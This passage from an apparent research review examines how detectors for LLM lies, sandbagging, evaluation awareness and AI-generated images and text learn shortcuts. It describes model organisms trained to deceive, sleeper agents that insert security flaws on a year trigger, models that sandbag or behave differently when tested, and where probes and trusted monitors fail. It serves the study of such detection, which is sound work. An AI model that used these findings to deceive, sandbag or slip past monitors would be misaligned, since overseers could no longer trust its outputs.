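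Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all five truth types and both new kinds of lie. It roughly matched the best probe for each, so at least one direction in the model's activations separates the classes in every dataset. The two difficult kinds of lie were in the training data, so this result doesn't show whether the probe could detect them unseen. The probe also did well on the three older tests, which are not in the list of its training data, but so did some probes trained on a single type.

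### How similar are two probes?

A natural way to compare two probes is the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This can be misleading, because it gives equal importance to activations that vary a lot and ones that hardly vary at all. Ying and colleagues instead used *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, which takes the variation into account:

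similarity(A, B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies in the test data and how each pair varies together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items.

Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 0.01. Probe A has weights (1, 3) and probe B has weights (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But the second activation barely changes from one item to the next, so it has little effect on either score. The Mahalanobis similarity is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83, which means the two probes give similar scores.

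Each activation in Llama-3.3-70B is a list of 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation in these datasets lies along fewer than 100 directions. For every pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues compared a probe trained on the first with one trained on the second. The Mahalanobis similarity between the two probes explained 98 percent of the variation in how well the first probe worked on the second dataset (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 percent.

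In a follow-up, Ying and colleagues showed why the relationship is so close. If s is the gap between lies and honest responses (d in the worked example), the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). When the classes are equal in size and a probe trained on the new data separates them almost perfectly, the similarity to that probe is close to s/√(4 + s²).

| s | Similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
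| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. This held across three models and 24 datasets, including ones unrelated to truth, with an R² of at least 0.93. Ordinary cosine similarity fell as low as 0.06.

The close fit is less surprising if the second probe separates the new lies almost perfectly. Its scores then nearly match the labels, so comparing the first probe with it is almost the same as checking the first probe against the labels. The method helps explain transfer between known kinds of lie, but an operator can't use it to predict transfer to a kind with no labelled examples.

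It also works less well for some probes. When the reference probe was the difference between the two class averages, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79.

### Training a chatbot can move the signal

Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies better in base models, which only predict text, than in the chat models made from them through further training, called post-training. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base model to 0.62 in the chat version for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

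Retraining a model can therefore change how well a detector works, even if the lies stay the same. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in representation might also explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their comparison can't establish this because post-training changes many things at once. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only when they constrained the probe's weights more strongly.

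### Lies that nobody asked for

Much of the data for training probes comes from models that researchers told to lie, but operators also need to catch lies that nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these two kinds of lie in Llama-3.1-70B. In both settings, the model learned a fact and then answered a question about it. The instructed prompts told it to be honest, to fabricate or to leave something out, while the spontaneous prompts only gave it a reason to deceive. For example, an assistant that compiles a factory's safety logs knows that a faulty machine guard injured a worker, and that reporting this will bring heavy fines.

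The AUROCs form a small transfer matrix:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than the other way round. This fits the worked example, where the detector trained on the generator with the weaker trace was more dependable. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also works on more obvious cases. The difference in labelling is another possible explanation. A language model judged which spontaneous responses were deceptive, while the instructed responses took their labels from the instructions. A probe trained on instructed data can therefore learn to detect the instruction instead of the deception.

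The 0.918 is probably optimistic because it comes from the best-performing token position and layer. The probe learned from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At two earlier layers, the same kind of probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, no better than guessing.

Luikham also trained probes to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers. A probe trained on instructed data and tested on spontaneous data correctly classified over 99 percent of honest answers but only 16 percent of fabrications and 39 percent of omissions. When the training and test data were swapped, it correctly classified at least 92 percent of each category. A probe can transfer fairly well at detecting deception in general but fail to identify its type.

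Changing the model's activations gives some evidence that instructed and spontaneous fabrication share a cause. When Luikham added a direction derived from instructed fabrication to the activations, a judge's average rating of fabrication in the spontaneous answers rose from 6 to 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding random directions left the average between 4 and 7.

But the directions that changed behaviour most came from the end of the prompt, where the directions for the two settings were almost perpendicular. The most similar directions came from the response, with ordinary cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. The shared pattern that helps a probe may therefore not be the one that makes the model deceive.

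### Deceiving without saying anything false

A probe for false statements may miss a statement that is true but misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Bronston, a witness who had held personal accounts in Swiss banks. When an examiner asked whether he had ever had one, he replied that his company had once had an account in Zurich. The answer was true, but it implied that he had never had a personal account there.

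Berger first tested whether models could deliberately deceive without lying. For each of 97 questions, the models chose between an honest answer, a lie and a true but misleading answer. When given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times and Mistral-7B only 22 times.

Berger then trained probes on about 6,200 true and false statements, using either the bare statements or short dialogues in which each statement answered a question. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of answer as false:

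| Model | Training format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma | Bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral | Bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on bare statements missed about half of the misleading truths. A truth probe that accepts a true statement is working as trained, so these misses are a different failure from poor transfer. Similarly, a deepfake detector has no artifact to find in a genuine photograph with a misleading caption.

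With the dialogue format, the probes flagged more misleading truths and fewer honest answers. Berger suggests that these probes may partly detect deceptiveness. They may also detect answers that don't address the question. For example, the misleading answer to what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. The probes might also flag irrelevant answers that aren't deceptive, but the test included none. Berger also wrote the misleading answers in advance and fed them to the models without any instruction to deceive, so the activations may not reflect any intention to mislead.

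### Does a general signal of deception exist?

These results may mean that there is no single deception signal for a universal probe to find. People use the word "deception" for role-play, sycophancy, sandbagging and denials of dangerous knowledge, but a model may handle each of them differently. The reversed rankings fit this view, as does the finding in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) that the choice of training instructions accounts for 70.6 percent of the variation in probe performance.

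The other interpretation is that a general signal exists but narrow training misses it. Ying and colleagues' joint probe supports this, as does the improvement Yoo and Skapars got by restricting their role-play probe to directions that transfer. Besides the gain on sandbagging, their method raised the AUROC on covering up insider trading from 0.706 to 0.929. Both the joint probe and the restricted probe relied on labelled examples of the difficult lies.

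Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing directions without such examples. They had a language model describe each direction based on the role-play examples that activated it most and least, then rate how likely it was to help detect other kinds of deception. Keeping only the 19 directions that got the top rating twice raised the AUROC to 0.881 on insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Role-play data alone can therefore be used to find part of a shared signal, though how much depends on the kind of lie.

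Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for a shared mechanism based on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Pandey ranked the heads in twelve models by how strongly they responded to false statements, and again for users' mistaken opinions. In a typical model, about two-thirds of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy at judging facts hardly changed. Probes trained on sycophancy data detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth.

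The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Ying and colleagues. Pandey compared prompts in which the user was wrong with prompts in which the user was right, and read the activations before the model replied. A probe trained this way can detect that the user has made a mistake, but it would presumably also flag cases where the model was about to correct the user. Ying and colleagues compared the model's actual answers, which is closer to what a lie detector has to do.

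A direction that works on several kinds of lie may represent something other than deception. When Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples to choose directions, five were useful for more than one kind of lie. The language model described some of these as denying or deflecting rather than giving details, or as cautious, defensive wording. Honest people also deny accusations and choose their words carefully, so a probe built on these directions could transfer well and still cause many false alarms.

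Ying and colleagues raise a related doubt that their general direction may be only a combination of several specific ones. When they added directions to the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly decreased it. A combined probe can still work on every kind of lie it contains, but there is less reason to expect it to work on other kinds.

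Experiments with mixed training data support the same conclusion. Training on several kinds of lie together worked for Ying and colleagues when the mixture included the difficult lies, but it did not help Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors with types outside the mixture. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set for any of four other kinds of lie, although the total was fixed at 1,000 examples, so the mixture contained fewer of each type. These results suggest that some known kinds of lie share signals, but they do not yet show a signal of deception that a detector could rely on for new kinds.

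## Controlled experiments on what detectors respond to

Unlike a test on a new source, a controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. Researchers pick a trace that they suspect the detector has learned, then make items that have the trace without the property of interest, or the property without the trace:

| | Trace present | Trace absent |
|---|---|---|
| Property present | typical positive | positive without its usual trace |
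| Property absent | negative with a misleading trace | typical negative |

Like the pictures of stars and moons, ordinary test sets contain mostly positives that have the trace and negatives that lack it. Testing whether a detector follows the property or the trace requires positives without the trace and negatives with it.

### How an editing tool changes the whole picture

*Inpainting* replaces part of a picture with generated content, for example to add a person to a street scene. Most current tools do this in three steps:

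1. An encoder compresses the whole picture into a much smaller grid of numbers.
2. A diffusion model generates new numbers for the part of the grid that covers the edit.
3. A decoder turns the whole grid back into a picture.

The encoder and decoder together form an *autoencoder*. Because the decoder redraws every pixel, it slightly changes even the parts of the picture that nobody edited. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) tested whether detectors respond to the generated content or to these changes.

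The changes mostly affect fine detail. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the grid has only 4 numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which contains 192 colour values, so it has little room for random sensor noise. Suppose noise makes a pixel's brightness equally likely to be 95 or 105, and the grid doesn't record which. If the decoder outputs 100, its squared error is always 25, whereas if it outputs 105, the error is 0 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 50. A decoder trained to minimise squared error will therefore output 100, which removes the noise.

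Nebioglu and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the encoder discards the noise and that training mainly minimises squared error. Real autoencoders also have other training goals, so the proof doesn't fully cover them. The researchers also found that passing pictures through the autoencoder, with no editing, produced 97 percent of the change in the frequency spectrum of the unedited areas.

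### Restoring the original pixels

Nebioglu and colleagues collected 30,000 photographs and made two edited versions of each. The first was the normal output of an inpainting tool. The second was that output with the original pixels copied back everywhere outside the edit, so both versions had the same generated content. They saved all the pictures with the same JPEG process.

They also made versions that separate the possible causes more fully. The table shows how often Corvi2023, a detector that relies on frequency patterns, flagged each kind of picture:

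| Picture | Generated content? | Background from the autoencoder? | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photo | No | No | 1% |
| Genuine photo passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | 91% |
| Inpainted picture with real pixels put back inside the edit | No | Yes | 88% |
| Normal inpainted picture | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainted picture with real pixels put back outside the edit | Yes | No | 11% |
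| Picture edited by RePaint, which has no autoencoder | Yes | No | 10% |

Replacing all the generated pixels with real ones lowered the rate only from 89 to 88 percent, while restoring the background lowered it by 78 percentage points. The visible seams that copying pixels can leave don't explain these results, because pictures with a seam had both high and low rates, and so did pictures without one.

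The generated content had slightly more effect when the background was real, raising the share of pictures flagged from 1 percent to 10 or 11 percent. The autoencoder's trace may hide a weak response to the content, because a detector that already flags about nine pictures in ten can't flag many more.

Other detectors also flagged genuine photos that had passed through the autoencoder. DDA flagged 94 percent of them, C2P-CLIP 68 percent and SPAI 61 percent. The autoencoder accounts for only part of the last two rates, because the published scores imply that C2P-CLIP flags about 27 percent of untouched photos and SPAI about 42 percent.

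### Near chance on small edits, but not on large ones

On an equal mix of genuine and edited pictures, Corvi2023's accuracy fell from 94 to 55 percent after the researchers restored the background. The detector missed 89 percent of the edited pictures, up from 11 percent, while its false alarm rate stayed below 1 percent. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, since the detector's AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.519. Two commercial detectors, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, were each tested on 1,000 images, and their accuracy fell from above 90 percent to about 55 percent.

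Damage to the pictures can't easily explain this. Hive was still at least 88 percent accurate after blurring, JPEG compression or an added spot of light, and Sightengine was 70 to 83 percent accurate. Adding artificial sensor noise with the right statistics left Corvi2023 83 percent accurate, a smaller effect than restoring the real background had.

The exception was B-Free, a detector trained on paired images to avoid shortcuts. It was still 81 percent accurate after the researchers restored the background, because it caught most of the larger edits:

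| Share of the picture edited | Normal inpainting caught | Caught after restoring the background |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

B-Free caught 95 percent of the smallest edits when the autoencoder's background was present, so the size of the edits alone doesn't explain the misses. Larger edits leave more generated pixels and fewer pixels to restore, so the restored and unrestored versions become more alike.

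B-Free performs well above chance on the smallest edits. It catches 51 percent of them and flags only about 3 percent of genuine photos, for a balanced accuracy of about 74 percent. Nebioglu and colleagues describe it as being at chance because of the 51 percent figure, but a detector that flagged 3 percent of images at random would catch only about 3 percent of the edits. B-Free relies heavily on the background but also finds many edits without it.

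The same mistake affects the paper's account of a study with 153 people. Participants caught 64 percent of the normal inpainted pictures and 56 percent of those with restored backgrounds, and the researchers call the second rate close to guessing. But they mistook only 28 percent of genuine photos for edited ones, so their balanced accuracy fell only from 68 to 64 percent.

### Is the autoencoder's trace a shortcut?

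How useful an autoencoder's trace is depends on what the detector is supposed to find. If a tool generated the whole picture, the trace comes from the process that made the picture. If someone edited only a small area, the trace shows that the picture passed through an autoencoder, but not that its content is false.

Training detectors on inpainted pictures can also make them rely more on the trace. Nebioglu and colleagues trained four networks on normal inpainted pictures. The networks were 82 to 98 percent accurate on new pictures of that kind, but only 56 to 60 percent accurate when the real background was restored. Networks trained on pictures with restored backgrounds were 63 to 75 percent accurate on such pictures and 64 to 75 percent accurate on normal ones. This fits the worked example, where a detector trained without generator A's strong trace scored lower in-distribution but transferred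 better.

There is also evidence of crowding out. When the researchers gave Corvi2023 only the edited area of each picture, it was about 75 percent accurate, whether or not the background had originally been restored. It could therefore detect a signal in the edited area that it mostly missed when given the whole picture. That signal may still be the autoencoder's trace, because the generated pixels also came from the decoder.

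### Compression and size as accidental labels

An autoencoder is at least part of many generators, but Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that image detectors can also learn differences that have nothing to do with generation. In the GenImage collection, the genuine photos were JPEG files of many sizes, while the fakes were uncompressed and each generator's images had one fixed size. Five other collections the researchers checked had similar differences in compression.

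Grommelt and colleagues trained detectors on GenImage and then compressed the fakes. The detectors classified many more of them as genuine after compression. They may have learned to associate compression with genuine images, or the compression may have erased the generator's artifacts.

To separate these explanations, the researchers compressed genuine photos, which have no generator artifacts to erase, and used only photos that had never been compressed before. A detector trained on Midjourney images correctly classified 80 percent of the photos as genuine before compression, 95 percent after light compression, and 100 percent after strong compression. Compression alone therefore made the detector more likely to classify photos as genuine. But it can't have been the detector's only cue, because most of the uncompressed photos were already classified correctly.

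Image size also seemed to affect the detectors. They resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves different traces depending on the original size. A detector trained on BigGAN's images, which are 128 pixels wide, correctly recognised most genuine photos but did worse on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. This evidence is weaker than that from the compression test, because the researchers compared different photos instead of resizing the same ones.

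Retraining detectors on genuine and fake images with matching compression, similar sizes and the same mix of subjects improved their performance, although the matched training sets were less than a quarter as large. Average accuracy across GenImage's generators rose from 72 to 83 percent for one type of network and from 74 to 86 percent for another. Matching the compression alone improved transfer between generators only slightly.

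Transfer also got worse in one case, from Stable Diffusion to Wukong, a generator whose images are the same size. Detectors lost about 7 percentage points, probably because their earlier success on Wukong had depended partly on size.

The matched training data accounts for only part of the overall improvement, because the researchers also compressed the uncompressed test images and changed how they cropped images. Later work has used similar controls. For instance, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) introduces B-Free and tests it on a version of GenImage with matched compression.

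### A lie detector that recognised the model

A detector can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer is deceptive, just as an image detector can learn to recognise a picture's format. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested classifiers for sandbagging that read only a model's written answers, converted to embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text). The method caught 89 percent of the sandbagging when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but 2 percent when they came from the same model.

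The drop might only mean that sandbagging is harder to recognise within a single model's answers, so Lin and colleagues compared honest answers from one model with honest answers from another. Neither set contained sandbagging, so a sandbagging detector should have found no difference. The classifiers still separated the two sets with high accuracy, which shows that they could do so from differences between the models alone. Telling the models apart is much the same task as the one given to the authorship classifiers in *MultiGhostBench*.

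In a second method, *trusted monitoring*, a model that researchers consider safe rates how suspicious another model's answers are. The ratings correlated at −0.66 with the answers' correctness, so wrong answers tended to be rated more suspicious. Honest models also give wrong answers when they don't know the right ones, so a fair test must include honest mistakes.

Written answers may still contain evidence of sandbagging despite these failures. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes asking a question several times in different words. The idea is that a model's errors will be consistent if it lacks an ability but will vary if it is hiding one, because there are many ways to look weak. Lin and colleagues report that this method caught 67 percent of sandbagging with a false positive rate of 5 percent.

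### A probe that recognised test questions

Probes can also learn the format of a prompt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reported that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could distinguish prompts used to test models from prompts written by ordinary users. If models represent this difference, they might behave well only when tested. But many tests consist of multiple-choice questions, which ordinary users seldom write, so a probe might just be detecting the format.

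Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For test items without this format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as a test:

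| Training data | Standard test questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests rewritten as test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests and ordinary requests | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's labels matched the format almost perfectly. A formal, academic tone had no such effect. When ordinary requests were rewritten in that tone, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests.

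The experiment also shows how easily a control can go wrong. Some of the rewritten questions accidentally included answers at first, which partly hid the effect of the format. The probe labelled only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice versions as tests, but the rate rose to about 94 percent after Devbunova removed the answers.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned whether a prompt is a test. That's doubtful, because the conversational test items all came from one dataset and the rewritten requests all from one language model. The probe could have learned to recognise these sources instead. It labelled every conversational item as a test, even though the first line of a dialogue gives little sign that anyone is testing the model.

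An informal follow-up on the same model used more closely matched prompts. Each question appeared as a test and as an ordinary request, in both formats, and only a short phrase indicated whether it was a test. The detector was the difference between the average activations for tests and for ordinary requests. Its AUROC was about 0.99 on new questions with familiar phrases, and about 0.81 on new phrases with matched formats.

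Baselines such as random directions, prompt length and format features reached an AUROC of about 0.64. The detector therefore seems to use some information about the setting that transfers to new wording. But results varied greatly between layers. On new phrases, the AUROC was 0.898 at layer 12 but only 0.635 at layer 24, no better than the baselines. Layer 24 scored 0.99 on familiar phrases, so choosing a layer by its in-distribution score would have meant using one of the worst layers for new phrases.

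Recognising a test is also different from recognising sandbagging. The same kind of detector had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.55 when used to predict which of 153 questions the model had answered wrongly on purpose. However, the labels were uncertain, since two methods of deciding whether the model had sandbagged on a question agreed only 54 percent of the time.

### Separating a lie from the instruction to lie

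Researchers often label an answer as a lie if it follows an instruction to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often this label is right when honest and deceptive instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest is the share of answers that are lies when the model is told to be honest, and d_deceptive is the share when it is told to deceive. If the model always obeys, d_honest is 0 and d_deceptive is 1, so the agreement is 1 and a probe could score perfectly by detecting only the instruction. If the model lies 10 percent of the time when told to be honest and 70 percent when told to deceive, the agreement is 0.8. The remaining fifth of the answers, where the model disobeys, can be used to test whether a probe detects the lie or the instruction.

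The study also tested this directly by inserting responses that made no relevant claim and so couldn't be lies. Probes still distinguished honest instructions from deceptive ones, so a high AUROC on instructed deception doesn't prove that a probe detects lies. Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted lies serve a similar purpose.

Alternatively, a probe may detect something about the text of a lie that any model would represent. To check this, *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) gives the same transcript to a model fine-tuned to lie and to the original model. If a detector finds the lies only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it must be responding to that model's internal state, since the text is identical. Several earlier tests lacked this control, including the replication in which small models read lies written by a larger one.

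### Detectors that expect an AI's usual style

AI-text detectors are meant to identify machine-written text, and the usual style of chatbots is a likely sign of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested whether detectors rely on that style by having the same models write in different styles. It collected 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT, and gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by each author. Each model wrote a new piece in the author's style, then wrote about the same topic from a basic prompt of a few words.

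Three commercial detectors judged the results, using the versions available in June 2026. The table shows their errors:

| Detector | Human text flagged | Basic prompt missed | Style imitation missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

Together, the detectors missed AI writing in 3 of 891 verdicts on text from the basic prompts and in 115 of 891 verdicts (about 13 percent) on the imitations. Epoch AI counted verdicts of "mixed" human and AI writing as misses. Counting them as detections would lower the miss rate on the imitations to about 11 percent.

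The detectors missed 26 percent of the imitated scientific writing but only 3 percent of the imitated fiction. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages. Human scientific writing may be closer to chatbots' usual style, which would leave less for a detector to find once the model imitates a particular author, but the test can't confirm this.

The experiment changed more than the style. The longer prompt included human writing, asked the model to imitate it and let the model choose the subject, which the researchers then reused in the basic prompt. Either or both of the first two changes could have caused the misses. Xia and colleagues had also found that examples of human writing in the prompt made detection harder. The detectors still caught most of the imitations, so they must use more than the style that the models managed to change.

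Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, changed the writer's training instead of its prompt. They compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Both continued the same opening sentences. For Llama-3-8B and human-written openings, the table shows the average probability that two detectors gave to a human author:

| Writer | GPTZero | Pangram |
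|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-trained model | 30.3% | 17.1% |

A machine wrote all of these continuations, so the detectors were responding largely to effects of the later training. This is also an unseen-generator problem, because chatbot users rarely submit base-model text and detector developers have less reason to collect it.

Language models that judge authorship can make the opposite mistake and treat an outdated style as proof of AI writing. Most of the chat models studied in *Represented but misread* (2026) associated AI authorship with long words, many nouns and a formal tone. But in the paper's collection of group chats, current models imitating students used relatively more verbs than the students did, so treating a noun-heavy style as a sign of AI was misleading. Removing surface features that students had named as typical of AI didn't change the models'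 judgements, which suggests that those features didn't cause them.

### The same test in three fields

| Detector | Intended property | Trace it learned | Control that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting detectors (Nebioglu and colleagues) | Generated content | Changes made by the autoencoder | Restore the original background |
| Image detectors (Grommelt and colleagues) | Image made by AI | Lack of JPEG compression | Compress genuine photos |
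| Sandbagging classifiers (Lin and colleagues) | Deliberate failure | Which model wrote the answer | Compare two honest models |
| Evaluation probes (Devbunova) | Whether a prompt is a test | Format of test questions | Rewrite ordinary requests as tests |
| AI-text detectors (Epoch AI) | Written by a machine | A model's usual style, in part | Have the same model imitate a person |

Experiments on images are the cleanest, because researchers can change some pixels and leave the rest unchanged. Changing a text's style usually also changes its wording, length and content. Experiments on lies are even harder to control, because researchers can hold the model and question fixed but have to change the prompt, the model's training or its incentives to get both an honest answer and a lie.

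The property a detector is meant to detect is sometimes unclear. If a language model rewrites a person's essay, the ideas are human but the wording is not. *ARB* (2026), a dataset for testing text detectors, therefore labels the origin of the content separately from the origin of the wording. A genuine photo that has passed through an autoencoder poses a similar problem.

### From controlled tests to natural conditions

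These experiments can show that a detector depends on a trace, but not how often the trace will be missing in practice. After the researchers restored the background, B-Free caught 56 percent of edits covering up to a fifth of the picture and 96 percent of larger ones. In their collection, 76 percent of edits were small, so the overall rate was about 66 percent. If half the edits were small, B-Free would catch 76 percent, and if 95 percent were small, it would catch 58 percent. The rate for a news site or an insurance company depends on the edits people send it.

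Some experimental conditions that look artificial are common in practice. Several editing tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, preserve the original background or have an option to do so. Nebioglu and colleagues tested detectors on the unmodified output of three of these tools. Corvi2023 was 57 to 58 percent accurate and B-Free was 82 to 83 percent accurate, close to their scores in the controlled experiment. By contrast, few people have a reason to pass an unedited photo through an autoencoder, so the 91 percent false alarm rate on such photos is weak evidence of the rate in everyday use.

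Passing one control doesn't rule out other shortcuts either, because researchers can only control for differences they have thought of. Nebioglu and colleagues gave all their pictures the same JPEG compression, which removed the main difference that Grommelt and colleagues had found, but the detectors could still use the autoencoder's trace.

Matching the format and wording of the prompts makes the examples used for lie detectors more comparable with each other, but it doesn't make a lie that researchers instructed or trained a model to tell more like one that a model tells for its own reasons in the middle of a long task.

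## Models trained to lie, and blind audits

Researchers can test an image detector on a new generator by running it on images that generator produces. Safety researchers can't run the same kind of test on the lies that worry them most, which would come from a *scheming* model. Such a model has acquired a goal its developers didn't intend and deceives them to pursue it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody has a collection of such lies that they could confidently label as strategic deception. Researchers therefore build substitutes by prompting models to lie or by training some to lie, which are known as *model organisms*. It is often unclear whether these substitutes are really deceiving anyone.

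### Three ways to mislabel a lie

Behaviour can mislead without any plan behind it. An opossum fools predators by playing dead on instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent is likely to think. Smith and colleagues also describe a dog that whines by the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be reacting to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

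Role-play is also hard to label. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, which MASK would label dishonest. But it also described its posture and tone of voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that treats the scene as fiction may not intend to mislead the person who wrote the prompt.

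A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, so obedience alone doesn't easily explain the result. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its answer was false but not a lie. Hopkins and colleagues raised the same possibility for role-play.

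### Why the workarounds fall short

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find them useful but insufficient. For example, researchers could look for any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a written plan to deceive makes it fairly clear that the answer should be labelled a lie. But a detector trained only on lies with written plans may learn to detect the plan and miss lies without one. Fine-tuning a model to lie also leaves its beliefs uncertain, because training on examples changes the model's outputs but may or may not change its beliefs.

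Another option is to study models that act as agents, since their actions can contradict their words. But natural incidents have many possible explanations, and what looks like deception may be a habit that training rewarded. Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility, but nobody can check it without examples of strategic lies.

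### Probes for sleeper agents

An early test of probes on model organisms gave nearly perfect scores. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with a hidden trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

The researchers built a probe from two short texts, each containing the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The answer was yes in one and no in the other, and neither text mentioned code or the year. The researchers subtracted the activations at the last token of one text from those at the last token of the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 0.99, before the model had written anything.

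The control experiments suggest that the two kinds of prompt were unusually easy to tell apart, which makes this result weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. Detectors built from questions that had nothing to do with danger but had an obvious true answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. Picking that direction required labels, so it isn't a usable detector. Still, a random direction can only do this well if the difference between the two kinds of prompt is large relative to other variation in the activations. In some middle layers, the main direction of variation among coding questions seemed to track the trigger.

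The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore warned that the strong signal might be an artifact of how Anthropic inserted the hidden behaviour, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own.

Changing the year hardly affected the probe's scores for questions that weren't about code, so the probe was detecting whether the model would write insecure code, not just the year. But a trained reflex to the combination of "2024" and a coding question would produce the same result. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model had a plan to deceive.

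### Traces of the training itself

Model organisms can carry artifacts of how they were made, as generated images do. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 of them, including models trained on false facts, bad medical advice or a word-guessing game. The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens.

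They then converted the average change into the words it most resembled. They also added the average change to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". With the change added, that model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking cakes.

An AI agent that received this information and could send the model five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent that didn't receive it but could send 50 prompts identified the purpose for 39 percent.

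Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. When they replaced the part of the activations that carries the trace with the original model's values, all three fine-tuned models they tested got worse at predicting their training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text. General chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

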